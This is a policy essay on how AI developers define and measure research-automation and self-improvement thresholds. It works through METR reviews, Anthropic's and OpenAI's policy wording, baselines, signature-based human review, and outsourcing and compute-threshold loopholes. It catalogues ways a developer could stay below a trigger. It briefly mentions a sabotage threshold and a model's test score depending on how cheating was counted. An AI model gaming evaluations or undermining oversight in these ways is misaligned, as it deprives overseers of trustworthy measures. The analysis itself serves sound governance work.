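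METR doubts that people can judge such effects accurately. In a randomised trial it published in 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial suggests that people can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. Staff surveys therefore won't always underestimate how much AI helps.

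METR first reviewed the Risk Report as it stood in April, including the miscounted answer. In an updated version of the review, METR expected Anthropic to acknowledge the missing answer and restore the word "modest", so it dropped those two objections. In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests, and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR also objected to treating full automation as the only danger. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction of research.

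For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, more neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage. It did not allege manipulation, and the circumstances give little reason to suspect it. Anthropic supplied the questions and the account of the follow-ups that exposed the weaknesses, and it let METR publish the review without redactions although it could have vetoed it. The case shows how much a figure can differ from the original answers without bad faith. A developer facing expensive duties could make the same choices on purpose, and an outsider would need the questionnaire and the first round of answers to notice.

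### The August report and the factor of two

By August, Anthropic had adopted its current policy, under which a doubling of the pace of AI progress can be enough. Its *Risk Report* that month, covering its models as of July 15, concluded that the company had not yet reached this point. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported that AI wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems and had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

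Anthropic was less sure of this than of its earlier assessments. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". As the tests became less informative, Anthropic had to base more of the finding on judgement.

METR published two reports on the question on November 5. The first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The second assessed the pace of research at Anthropic as of October. Its main result, as given in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had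 between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

That same week, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, read the published results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

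Some of the difference between August and November may be real, since the models improved in between. But METR used the word "plausible" about the same July models that Anthropic had placed below the threshold. With an interval from 1.3 to 3, a careful reader could defend either answer, and a developer that wanted to delay its duties would only have to insist on certainty that the threshold had been crossed.

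### What the speed-up is compared with

A speed-up is a ratio, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the current rate. Anthropic's policy gives an example calculation. In the baseline year, the company trains with three times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows 9-fold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

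Because this kind of growth multiplies, logarithms are needed to compare two rates. If effective computing power grew b-fold a year in the baseline period and grows g-fold a year now, progress has sped up by a factor of

ln g / ln b

Suppose a developer observes 40-fold growth. If the baseline is 9-fold growth, the speed-up is 3.69 / 2.20, or 1.68, which is below the threshold, but lowering the baseline to 6-fold raises the speed-up to 3.69 / 1.79, or 2.06, which is above it.

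| Baseline growth per year | Growth that counts as double the rate | Speed-up if observed growth is 40-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 25-fold | 2.29 |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 2.06 |
| 9-fold | 81-fold | 1.68 |
| 12-fold | 144-fold | 1.48 |

Any baseline above the square root of 40, about 6.3, keeps the developer under the threshold, and any baseline below it puts the developer over. The difference between a baseline of 6 and one of 9 could come from a single disagreement about whether algorithms were becoming two or three times as efficient each year while computing power tripled. Nobody can observe that efficiency gain directly. In February, Anthropic described estimating how much more computing power its previous model would have needed to match a new one, and called this work early-stage.

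The choice of baseline period also affects the measured speed-up. Under Anthropic's policy, the baseline is the higher of the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models, in both cases without significant AI contributions to the research. AI assistance grew gradually, so somebody has to decide when it became significant. A later cut-off brings faster recent years into the baseline and makes the speed-up look smaller. METR's comparison period ran until October 2025, by which time researchers were already using AI agents to write code. If those agents had sped up research, a baseline free of AI would be lower, and the true speed-up would be more than twofold.

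A baseline that moves forward each year would make a threshold even harder to reach. Suppose progress speeds up by half every year, so that growth goes from 9-fold to 27-fold and then to about 140-fold. The speed-up is 2.25 by the third year when compared with the first, but it is always 1.5 when compared with the year before, so a developer using the moving baseline never reaches a threshold of two. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by tying the baseline to a time before AI contributed much.

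The policy also requires that automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The 6-fold baseline combines 3-fold growth in computing power with 2-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. If the 40-fold growth combines 5-fold and 8-fold growth in the same two factors, computing power accounts for 27% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale and efficiency for 73%. The developer could still attribute the efficiency gains to the people it had hired. Anthropic's word "plausible" limits this argument, because a company can't escape the condition just by pointing to another possible cause. A law that made the regulator prove the cause would be much easier for developers to avoid.

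The policy also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In the February report, the median respondent thought AI had doubled their own productivity, while Anthropic's best estimate, in which it had low confidence, was that progress had been relatively steady for about a year. A developer free to choose between these measures could report either a doubling or almost no change.

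### Choosing which results to report

Most tests give slightly different scores each time, so a company can run one repeatedly and choose which score to publish. Suppose a model averages 62% on a test, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten runs will average about 56%, so a company that publishes only that score will understate the model's average by about 6 points, even though the score is genuine.

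AI companies have already benefited from choosing which of their test results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. Its operators let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4, and calculated that choosing the best of many scores inflates a model's ranking. The operators disputed parts of the analysis. These companies selected high scores, but a developer trying to avoid a legal trigger could select low ones in the same way unless it had to disclose every run.

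Selection can also affect the evidence behind a published conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still share its overall conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. The redactions are weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding a high figure, since METR could publish a conclusion less favourable to the company than the one in its own August report.

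METR had weaker formal protection when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

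## Defining the tasks and the human role narrowly

A developer could measure its research accurately and still stay below a trigger because of how the rule defines the work. Suppose an AI agent designs an experiment, writes the code and runs it, and a researcher glances at the result before the agent starts another. The developer could accurately describe this as either automated research or a researcher using a coding tool. If it chose the second description, a rule limited to work that AI does by itself might not apply.

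Companies have already written such definitions for their voluntary policies, and their wording can become part of law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) applies parts of its policy in the document explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements.

### Anthropic's current wording

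Anthropic considers its threshold met if it determines that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. A company that wanted to stay below this threshold could interpret almost every part of it in its own favor.

Models that do 99% of the researchers' work don't "fully substitute" for them, so the company would only have to point to one task that the models still do badly, such as deciding which of two expensive training runs should get the chips. The words "entire set" also make the condition depend on the hardest job to automate, so it would not apply even if models could replace 990 of 1,000 researchers.

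A company could also try to avoid the threshold by giving research titles to the employees who are hardest for AI to replace. For example, it could call somebody a researcher who spends most of the week negotiating with chip suppliers, and then report truthfully that no model could do that person's job.

Whether models fall within the factor of five depends on how a company prices its own computing power. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year, and models could do the same work on chips that cost the company $4 million a year to run. The models are within the $5 million limit. But if the company could rent those chips to customers for $6 million, it could count that as the cost, which would put the models over the limit.

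The phrase "would be able to" is harder to get around, because it makes the condition depend on what the models could do, whatever the company uses them for. Keeping the whole research staff to approve the models' work would make no difference if the models could manage without them. However, nobody can observe this directly while the staff are still there, so the policy leaves Anthropic to judge what would happen if they left.

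The policy's alternative condition is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that this does not include cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools doubled it again, progress would be twice as fast as without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate, and that a steady trend might just continue. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

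The reasoning is coherent, but it doesn't cover a company whose research has come to depend on AI. Anthropic addresses some of that danger elsewhere in the policy, with a separate threshold for AI systems that it relies on heavily and might be able to sabotage its work. The July change took effect a week before the date covered by the August Risk Report, which found that Anthropic had not reached the research automation threshold. The change probably didn't decide that finding because, according to Benzinga, Anthropic also believed that its work was not moving twice as fast as it would without AI, so it would not have reached the threshold on the broader reading either.

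### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covered a model that could do the whole job of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Under the May 2025 version, a model at this level required stronger protection against theft and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. The upper level, AI R&D-5, covered a model that could dramatically accelerate "the rate of effective scaling", and required at least enough security to stop state-backed thieves.

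"Remote-only" excluded work that must be done on site, which made the lower level easier to reach. "Entry-level" was less clear, because even a junior researcher soon learns whom to ask and what the company cares about. Anthropic later counted a lack of such organisational knowledge against Opus 4.6. At first Anthropic could put off these questions by accepting a simpler test, which put a model below both levels if it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Once a model could do those tasks, Anthropic had to test for the full threshold.

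On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was close to what the lower level would have required.

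Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the entry-level threshold. The new policy had a single threshold for automated research, which would apply once Anthropic judged a model capable of making two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. A model that could replace every junior researcher but did not speed up progress that much would no longer reach any threshold for automated research.

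The rewrite also changed the default when it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. Under the new one, the threshold applies once Anthropic determines that a model has reached it. A company facing expensive duties would much prefer the new policy, because uncertain cases would count as below the threshold.

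Anthropic had said its old thresholds were too ambiguous, and it had come to see a fixed list of safeguards for future models as too rigid. Version 3.0 instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. Anthropic wrote that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible, but it did not add any.

One of Mowshowitz's main complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was that the policy had no earlier threshold. He wanted one somewhere between what Opus 4.6 could do and a doubling of progress, which he thought was dangerously late for a threshold. He also objected that precise language had become vague throughout, and that Anthropic would judge the strength of its own argument. In his view, the old levels had been valuable because they forced the company to do what it had promised or admit that it hadn't.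 He acknowledged that if a government had the power to reject such arguments instead, it could use that power as leverage over a company for other purposes.

The record doesn't establish why Anthropic removed the threshold, although doing so two weeks after struggling to rule out that it had been crossed looks suspicious. Anthropic had described the difficulty publicly before the rewrite, published the sabotage report even though its finding did not require one, and changed most of the policy along with the threshold. The episode is better evidence of how much a developer gains from being able to edit its own trigger than of Anthropic's motive.

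In April, version 3.1 clarified the meaning of "doubling". Readers had noticed that the February wording could refer either to the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose overall capabilities and called the change minor, although the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes". The choice mattered because the median respondent in the February survey thought AI had already doubled their productivity, so on the productivity reading Anthropic would have been at the threshold by its own staff's estimate.

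Anthropic had a good reason for its choice, since more productive researchers don't necessarily bring faster progress. But a developer would reach a productivity threshold earlier and could check it more easily, so a rule meant to give warning might need one.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of AI self-improvement, High and Critical. OpenAI must strengthen its security controls at High, but at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A company bound by these definitions would therefore have a much stronger reason to dispute whether it had reached Critical than whether it had reached High.

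A model reaches High if its impact, compared with researchers' position in 2024, is equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineering assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist or new generations of models arriving, for several months, in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation and four weeks as an example of the shortened time.

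| Phrase | Level | What a company could argue it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "every OpenAI researcher" | High | A model that transforms the work of programmers but hardly helps theorists |
| "mid-career research engineer" | High | Any amount of simpler work, however quickly the model does it |
| "fully automated" | Critical | Research in which people still approve some of the steps |
| "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Critical | A model that beats most scientists but not the best, or a group of agents that is superhuman only as a team |
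| "generational model improvement" | Critical | A series of small upgrades, none as large as the step from o1 to o3 |
| "sustainably for several months" | Critical | A very fast spring followed by a slow June |

The fixed comparison with 2024 is a strength because it rules out a moving baseline. But a developer can keep a model's "impact" low more easily than its ability. A model that could do an engineer's work has little impact if only a few researchers have access to it.

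*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement in September that AI agents now did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. By simple counting, that is three assistants per researcher. In the same month, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below High. Both statements can be true if much of the agents' work was easier than what a mid-career engineer does, or if the help was spread unevenly among researchers. A regulator would need to know which was the case, and the three-to-one figure doesn't show this.

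The word "fully" may matter most. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, sets the goal of building an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to remain part of "the self-improvement loop". Keeping people involved is a sensible safety measure, but it would also allow a company to argue that its research was never fully automated, however little those people did. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up partly guards against this argument, since it can occur with people still involved.

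### The criticism of OpenAI's Critical level

The May 2026 essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued that the Critical level comes too late, is self-certified and cannot be measured.

The complaint about lateness assumes that research would run at five times the 2024 pace for "several months" before the halt. If that means six months, it would produce 30 months' worth of progress, which the essay rounds up to about three years. Anthropic's threshold, by comparison, is a twofold speed-up. The essay largely dismisses the other sign, the superhuman scientist, because by then the model would already be better at AI research than the best people. That goes a little too far, because experiments still take time to run on limited chips. Such an agent could therefore exist well before progress reached five times its old pace, and recognising it would then give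 some warning.

The essay cites the GPT-5.5 system card as an example of self-certification. Outside organisations tested the model's biological and cybersecurity capabilities, but self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator. OpenAI alone therefore judged the category in which a Critical finding would halt its own research.

The framework also doesn't define a "generational" improvement or give a method for deciding whether two improvements are equivalent. Even the best-measured part of AI progress, improvement in pretraining algorithms, is uncertain. The essay cites an Epoch AI estimate of its pace with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Given that threefold range, a company could dispute a fivefold acceleration for a long time.

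The essay proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher would take, without AI, to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. The essay describes the exact figure as somewhat arbitrary and treats committing to a concrete number in advance as more important. In May, it projected that models would reach the threshold in about two years, with time horizons doubling every 3.5 months.

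That now looks optimistic. Two months of full-time work is about 333 hours, and public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks by November. At the essay's rate of doubling, they would reach 333 hours in about 13 months. A fixed number removes the argument over what "generational" means, but people could still argue over how to count a test result, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating. Nobody yet has a large set of tasks that take a person two months, either.

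OpenAI did not reply in the comments under the essay, but its later conduct answers part of the criticism. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, the company declared that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first time it had applied that level to any model. So OpenAI is willing to apply its most serious label to its own models. But testers can check whether a model meets the cybersecurity definition, which covers finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems and writing working attacks on them. The self-improvement definition includes nothing that testers can check in the same way. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework, so the wording may change.

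### Three ways around a definition

Lawyers have dealt with similar problems in other fields. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) sorts the ways a firm might lawfully defeat the purpose of the EU AI Act into three tiers, based on how much of the Act still applies to the firm afterwards.

In the scope tier, a firm arranges its activities so that the law doesn't apply. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that were not technically "genetically modified". In the exemptions tier, the law covers the firm's field, but the firm fits itself into an exception. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exception for scientific research. In the categories tier, the firm accepts that the law applies and aims for a category with lighter obligations. Chrysler designed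 a 2001 car to count as a light truck under US environmental rules.

A research automation trigger could fail in all three ways. A developer could describe its agents' work as ordinary software maintenance, which would put that work out of scope. It could claim an exemption for safety research. Or it could accept that its agents do AI research but classify them as assisting people, if assistance carried lighter duties than automation.

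The AI Act's exemption for research would be especially damaging if lawmakers copied it into such a trigger. It covers AI systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and Yew and colleagues note that it does not clearly exclude commercial research. They worry that firms could label work as research while knowing that the results might end up in products. Even if no firm did this, an internal model that does only AI research has research as its sole purpose, so the exemption would remove exactly the systems the trigger is meant to cover. A narrower exemption for safety research would still cause disputes, because an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its commercial value.

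Yew and colleagues also describe human "veneers". The Act defines an AI system as machine-based and designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy", so a firm could put a person between the AI and the final decision and argue that the system only gives advice and has no real autonomy. The person may change very little, because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice and pass on its mistakes. Legal scholars have described a similar way around US medical device rules, in which a firm places a medical professional at the output end of the technology.

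These are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of firms avoiding the AI Act so far, and they support their account with precedents from other industries. They also warn that courts have not yet interpreted the Act and may reject some of these arguments. The argument about advice seems vulnerable, since "varying levels of autonomy" could easily include a low level. But a trigger based on the share of research that AI does without human review would give a firm a much better argument, because the measurement would depend on whether a person reviewed the work.

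### What a two-minute signature does

Suppose a laboratory completes 100 research tasks in a week. AI does 80 of them without any human review, and people do or check the other 20. If a is the number of tasks that AI completes without review, r is the number of those to which the company then adds a review, and n is the total, the unreviewed share is

(a − r) / n

Suppose AI completes 80 of a company's 100 research tasks without human involvement, so the automated share is 80%. The company then asks a researcher to approve 50 of those finished tasks, which takes two minutes each, or 100 minutes in total. The share falls to (80 − 50) / 100, or 30%. The AI does the same work as before, and if the researcher approves everything, the results are also the same. To get below a threshold of 50%, the company would need only 31 approvals, which would take 62 minutes.

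The method stays cheap at large scale. A company with 100,000 tasks a year could make the same reduction with 50,000 signatures, which would take about 1,670 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. If crossing the threshold triggered duties costing $100 million a year, signing would be one of the cheapest ways to avoid them.

The company could also change the total number of tasks. If it divided each of the 20 tasks involving people into three smaller ones, it would record 60 such tasks and 80 done by AI. The unreviewed share would fall from 80% to 57% without any signatures, and to 21% with the 50 signatures.

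A signature after a brief review could reflect sensible practice or an attempt to lower the automation figure. Two minutes may be plenty for a routine change that automatic tests have already checked, and companies review code for reasons unrelated to regulation. Under the monitoring bill before the House, developers would be asked how far AI worked "without human review", so the resulting estimates would depend on what each developer accepts as a review.

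### A public list of research tasks

One remedy is to stop developers from drawing up their own list of tasks. Epoch AI has published a first version of a public list, with more than sixty tasks in six categories that cover the work of a frontier AI company. The category for running experiments and systems, for example, includes monitoring training runs, keeping large groups of chips working and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates.

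The model for the list is O*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations that economists use to study automation. O*NET itself is too general for this purpose. For example, one of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI wants a more detailed list mainly to improve forecasts, and also suggests that companies could use it as a common vocabulary in their reports. Epoch AI does not propose the list as a legal trigger.

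If a law adopted such a list, a developer could no longer lower its figure by dividing human tasks into smaller pieces. It could still dispute the ratings, which Epoch AI calls "quite subjective", and argue for a lower rating on any task where a person signs off. A simple count would also give a minor chore the same weight as choosing the next big experiment, unless the law weighted them differently.

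The larger difficulty is that the tasks involved in research change. Suppose the threshold is 75% and AI has automated 45 of the 60 tasks on a list, which puts the developer exactly at the threshold. The developer then reorganises its research around teams of agents that pass results to one another, so that ten of the automated tasks, such as writing memos that summarise findings, no longer exist. AI now does 35 of the 60 listed tasks, or 58%. Removing the obsolete tasks from the list gives 35 out of 50, or 70%. Either way, the developer falls below the threshold because its research has become more automated.

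Epoch AI concedes that a list based on human work would "completely miss the action" if AI made progress by very different routes, and gives the summary memo as an example of a task that AI systems might not need. A regulator could update the list every year, but each update would give developers another chance to argue for favourable definitions. The regulator could reduce this risk by calculating the figure on both the old and new lists for a year, which would show any sudden drop caused by the revision.

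### Review that can change the outcome

The other remedy is to count a review only if it could change the outcome. The reviewer would need enough time and information to find a mistake, and the authority to reject the work. This fits Yew and colleagues' recommendation that lawmakers make clear that the AI Act still covers systems with a human veneer. In the example, if the researcher had no power to refuse, the 50 signatures would no longer count and the unreviewed share would return to 80%.

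A developer can easily give reviewers formal authority to reject work, so an auditor would have to check whether they use it. The rejection rate is a poor guide, since a reviewer who approves everything may be careless or may be looking at excellent work. The auditor could learn more by secretly inserting ten known mistakes among the finished tasks. If a reviewer approved all ten, the auditor could refuse to count that person's reviews. Real reviews would also take more time than automatic approvals. At half an hour each, 50,000 reviews would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for a dozen full-time staff, and the agents might have to wait for the answers.

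This test works best when a person can understand the task in a reasonable time. As agents take on projects that would take a skilled researcher weeks, a reviewer may have the authority to reject the result but no practical way to judge whether they should. The reviewer might then rely on another AI system to summarise the work, and their decision would depend on what the summary left out.

Tasks can also grow until one approval covers almost all the work. A researcher who reviews a team of agents' plan on Monday can change the outcome, for instance by redirecting the team. If the researcher approves the plan, the agents may make ten thousand smaller decisions before Friday, and the company could record all of them as part of a human-reviewed project. A rule could limit how much work a single approval covers, but regulators would have to revise the limit as agents became able to work longer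 on their own.

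## Spreading the work across companies, contractors and models

Even a strict rule about human review applies only to research that counts as the developer's own. A developer could therefore avoid the rule for part of its research by having another company run that part, without changing its own agents or their reviewers.

### How moving work changes the figure

Suppose a group uses 1,000 units of computing power for research in a year, and AI agents run 600 of them. That share is 60%, which is above the trigger's threshold of 50%. The group then moves 300 of the agent-run units to an outside contractor, which runs the same agents on the same experiments and sends back the results. Agents now run 300 of the group's remaining 700 units, or 43%, so the group is below the trigger, although agents still run 600 of the 1,000 units overall.

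If a group runs N units, A of them with agents, and moves x agent-run units elsewhere, its automated share becomes

(A − x) / (N − x)

The share falls because all the work moved out is automated. In this example, moving 200 units brings the group to exactly 50%, so moving slightly more lets it avoid the trigger.

An aggregation rule counts the activities of linked companies, contractors or models together. It would add the contractor's 300 units back to both the numerator and the denominator, bringing the figure back to 60%.

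Without such a rule, the contractor might not reach the threshold either. If people at the contractor run another 700 units for other clients, its own automated share is 30%. A contractor with no other clients would be 100% automated, but it might be too small for the law to cover.

The direct cost could be low. If a unit costs $500,000 a year, the 300 units cost $150 million a year. A contractor that charges 10% more would add $15 million, compared with the $100 million that the duties cost in the earlier example.

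A badly written aggregation rule could also help a developer avoid the duties. Suppose the group's own research doesn't change, but it owns another company in which people do 300 units of research on an unrelated product. Counting those units lowers the group's automated share from 60% (600 of 1,000) to 46% (600 of 1,300). A rule could prevent this by applying the duties if either the whole group or any single company in it reaches the threshold.

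### Subsidiaries, joint ventures and foreign affiliates

A subsidiary is the easiest place for a developer to move the work. If the law applies to each legal entity separately, the subsidiary's work doesn't count toward the parent's total. The parent keeps its secrets because it owns the subsidiary, but it may lose some of the benefit of shared computing. A laboratory with one pool of chips can give them to whichever experiment looks most promising, while two companies that want to look separate need their own budgets and a contract for each exchange. A common-control rule, which combines companies with the same owner, would count the subsidiary's work toward the parent's total.

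A joint venture's work is harder to attribute. Suppose the group puts 400 agent-run units into a venture that it owns equally with a partner. Of the group's remaining 600 units, 200 are agent-run, or 33%. If the law assigns each owner half of the venture's work, the group's figure is 400 out of 800, or exactly 50%. If the law assigns each owner all of it, the figure is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Full attribution is harder to game, but it counts the same work twice when a regulator totals the industry's work. The drawback for the developer is that it must share its results with the partner, which may be a competitor, and get the partner's agreement when plans change.

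If a law counts only domestic research, a developer could keep some of its work from being counted by moving it to a foreign affiliate. The developer would then have to protect its models and code in another country, and export controls may limit which chips it can use there. Yew and colleagues describe how a firm might try to avoid the EU AI Act in a similar way. The Act applies to foreign systems if their output is used in the EU, so the firm could run its models abroad and send their output to a person outside the EU, who makes a decision that affects people in the EU. Similarly, an affiliate's AI agents could run experiments abroad, and a researcher there could send only the conclusions to the parent company.

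Courts may not accept such arguments. When Google was sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law, it argued that its conduct had taken place on remote servers. Yew and colleagues report that the court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address. A research automation trigger could similarly count all research that contributes to a model developed or sold in the country, wherever that research takes place.

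### Contractors and research bought as a service

A contractor usually follows the developer's instructions, but a research service could sell only a result, such as a training method that produces an equally good model with 10% less computing power. The buyer might never learn whether people or AI agents found the method, and could truthfully tell a regulator that it had no records of automation.

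The main drawback of outsourcing is probably the loss of secrecy. The contractor learns which ideas the developer is testing and which ones failed, and it may also work for rivals. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for fear of helping competitors move faster, which suggests that developers value this information highly. Outsourcing can also slow research, since the developer has to write specifications and hand over code.

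A law could count this work by attributing research to whoever commissions it and requiring the developer's contracts to include access to the supplier's records. It would also need to make one company clearly responsible for the report. Yew and colleagues warn of "finger-pointing" between companies with different legal roles. They cite a dispute over European privacy law in which Microsoft argued that a school, not Microsoft, was responsible for giving students information about their data.

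New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are engaged in academic research. If a research automation trigger copied that exemption, a developer could try to avoid the trigger by paying a university to run experiments with AI agents and using the published results.

Outsourcing can also weaken whistleblower protection. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers or violations to the authorities. An analysis of the bill by the California Legislature lists the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes made before it passed. A developer that outsourced its most automated research would therefore have fewer insiders covered by SB 53, though contractors may have protection under other laws.

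No AI developer is known to have moved research into another company to stay below a research automation threshold. The current thresholds are voluntary, so a developer that found one too burdensome could change its policy rather than move the work. Developers also have ordinary reasons to use subsidiaries, partners and contractors, so their corporate structure alone is weak evidence of motive.

### Splitting one project among several models

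A developer can also divide the work among its own models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would apply to "any model" with a certain capability, and a trigger based on AI's share of research could likewise apply to each model separately. If three specialised models each did 20% of a company's research, AI would do 60% of it, but no model would reach a 50% threshold. The company would have to train and maintain three models, and might lose some of the advantage of a single system that has context on the whole project. This would be a small burden for a company that already uses several models. To prevent this kind of avoidance, a rule could count the combined work of all AI systems in the same research programme.

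The developer could instead split a model's development into stages. Suppose research on the initial training uses 500 units, 40% of them run by agents, and research on later training uses another 500, 80% of them run by agents. Overall, the research is 60% automated. If the company reported the stages as separate projects, a 50% trigger would cover only the later one, and the initial training could continue without the new duties. Keeping the projects apart would slow the exchange of results between the two teams. A rule that counted all the research behind a finished model would treat both stages as one project.

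### Loopholes in training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers have already met this problem in rules based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, but a later order revoked it in January 2025 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos 2025) examines how developers could make their models more capable while keeping the counted compute below such limits.

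Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. If a law counted only the original training, a developer could stop just below the threshold, carry out a second large training run and call it fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They wanted a limit at which extra training produces a clear improvement in general ability. In the data they used, a model's prediction error varied by about 1%, so they required a 2% reduction. Error in their formula falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, which means that compute must grow by a factor of

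0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%. The limit would exempt most ordinary fine-tuning, which typically uses less than 1% of the original compute. But it would also miss some important cases, such as a method Pistillo and Villalobos mention that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

Model reuse means building a new model with the help of an existing one. In distillation, the most common form, a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given capability level up to about tenfold. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student that falls below the threshold.

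They propose two fixes. A law could cover the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for any reused model. The savings in the studies they cite range from twofold to 50-fold, so a tenfold reduction would be too strict for some models and too lenient for others. The first fix avoids having to guess the size of the savings, but the regulator has to know that the teacher exists.

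A related technique, model expansion, adds untrained parts to a trained model and then continues training. It saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering a 10^26 threshold to 5 × 10^25 for expanded models or, more cautiously, to 2 × 10^25.

A smaller model can sometimes match a larger one if it uses more compute at inference (when answering a request), by working for longer or making many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. By this estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations that used 10^14 operations per request, instead of the normal 10^11, should count as one trained with 10^26. They acknowledge that regulators would find this extra compute hard to monitor, and that the higher cost of every request might deter developers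 from using it.

### Which repairs carry over to research automation

The figures of 15% and tenfold don't apply to research automation triggers, because they relate training compute to capability, whereas these triggers measure how much research AI does or how fast the field moves. If a trigger adds up all the work that AI does in a company, how the company trained the models makes no difference.

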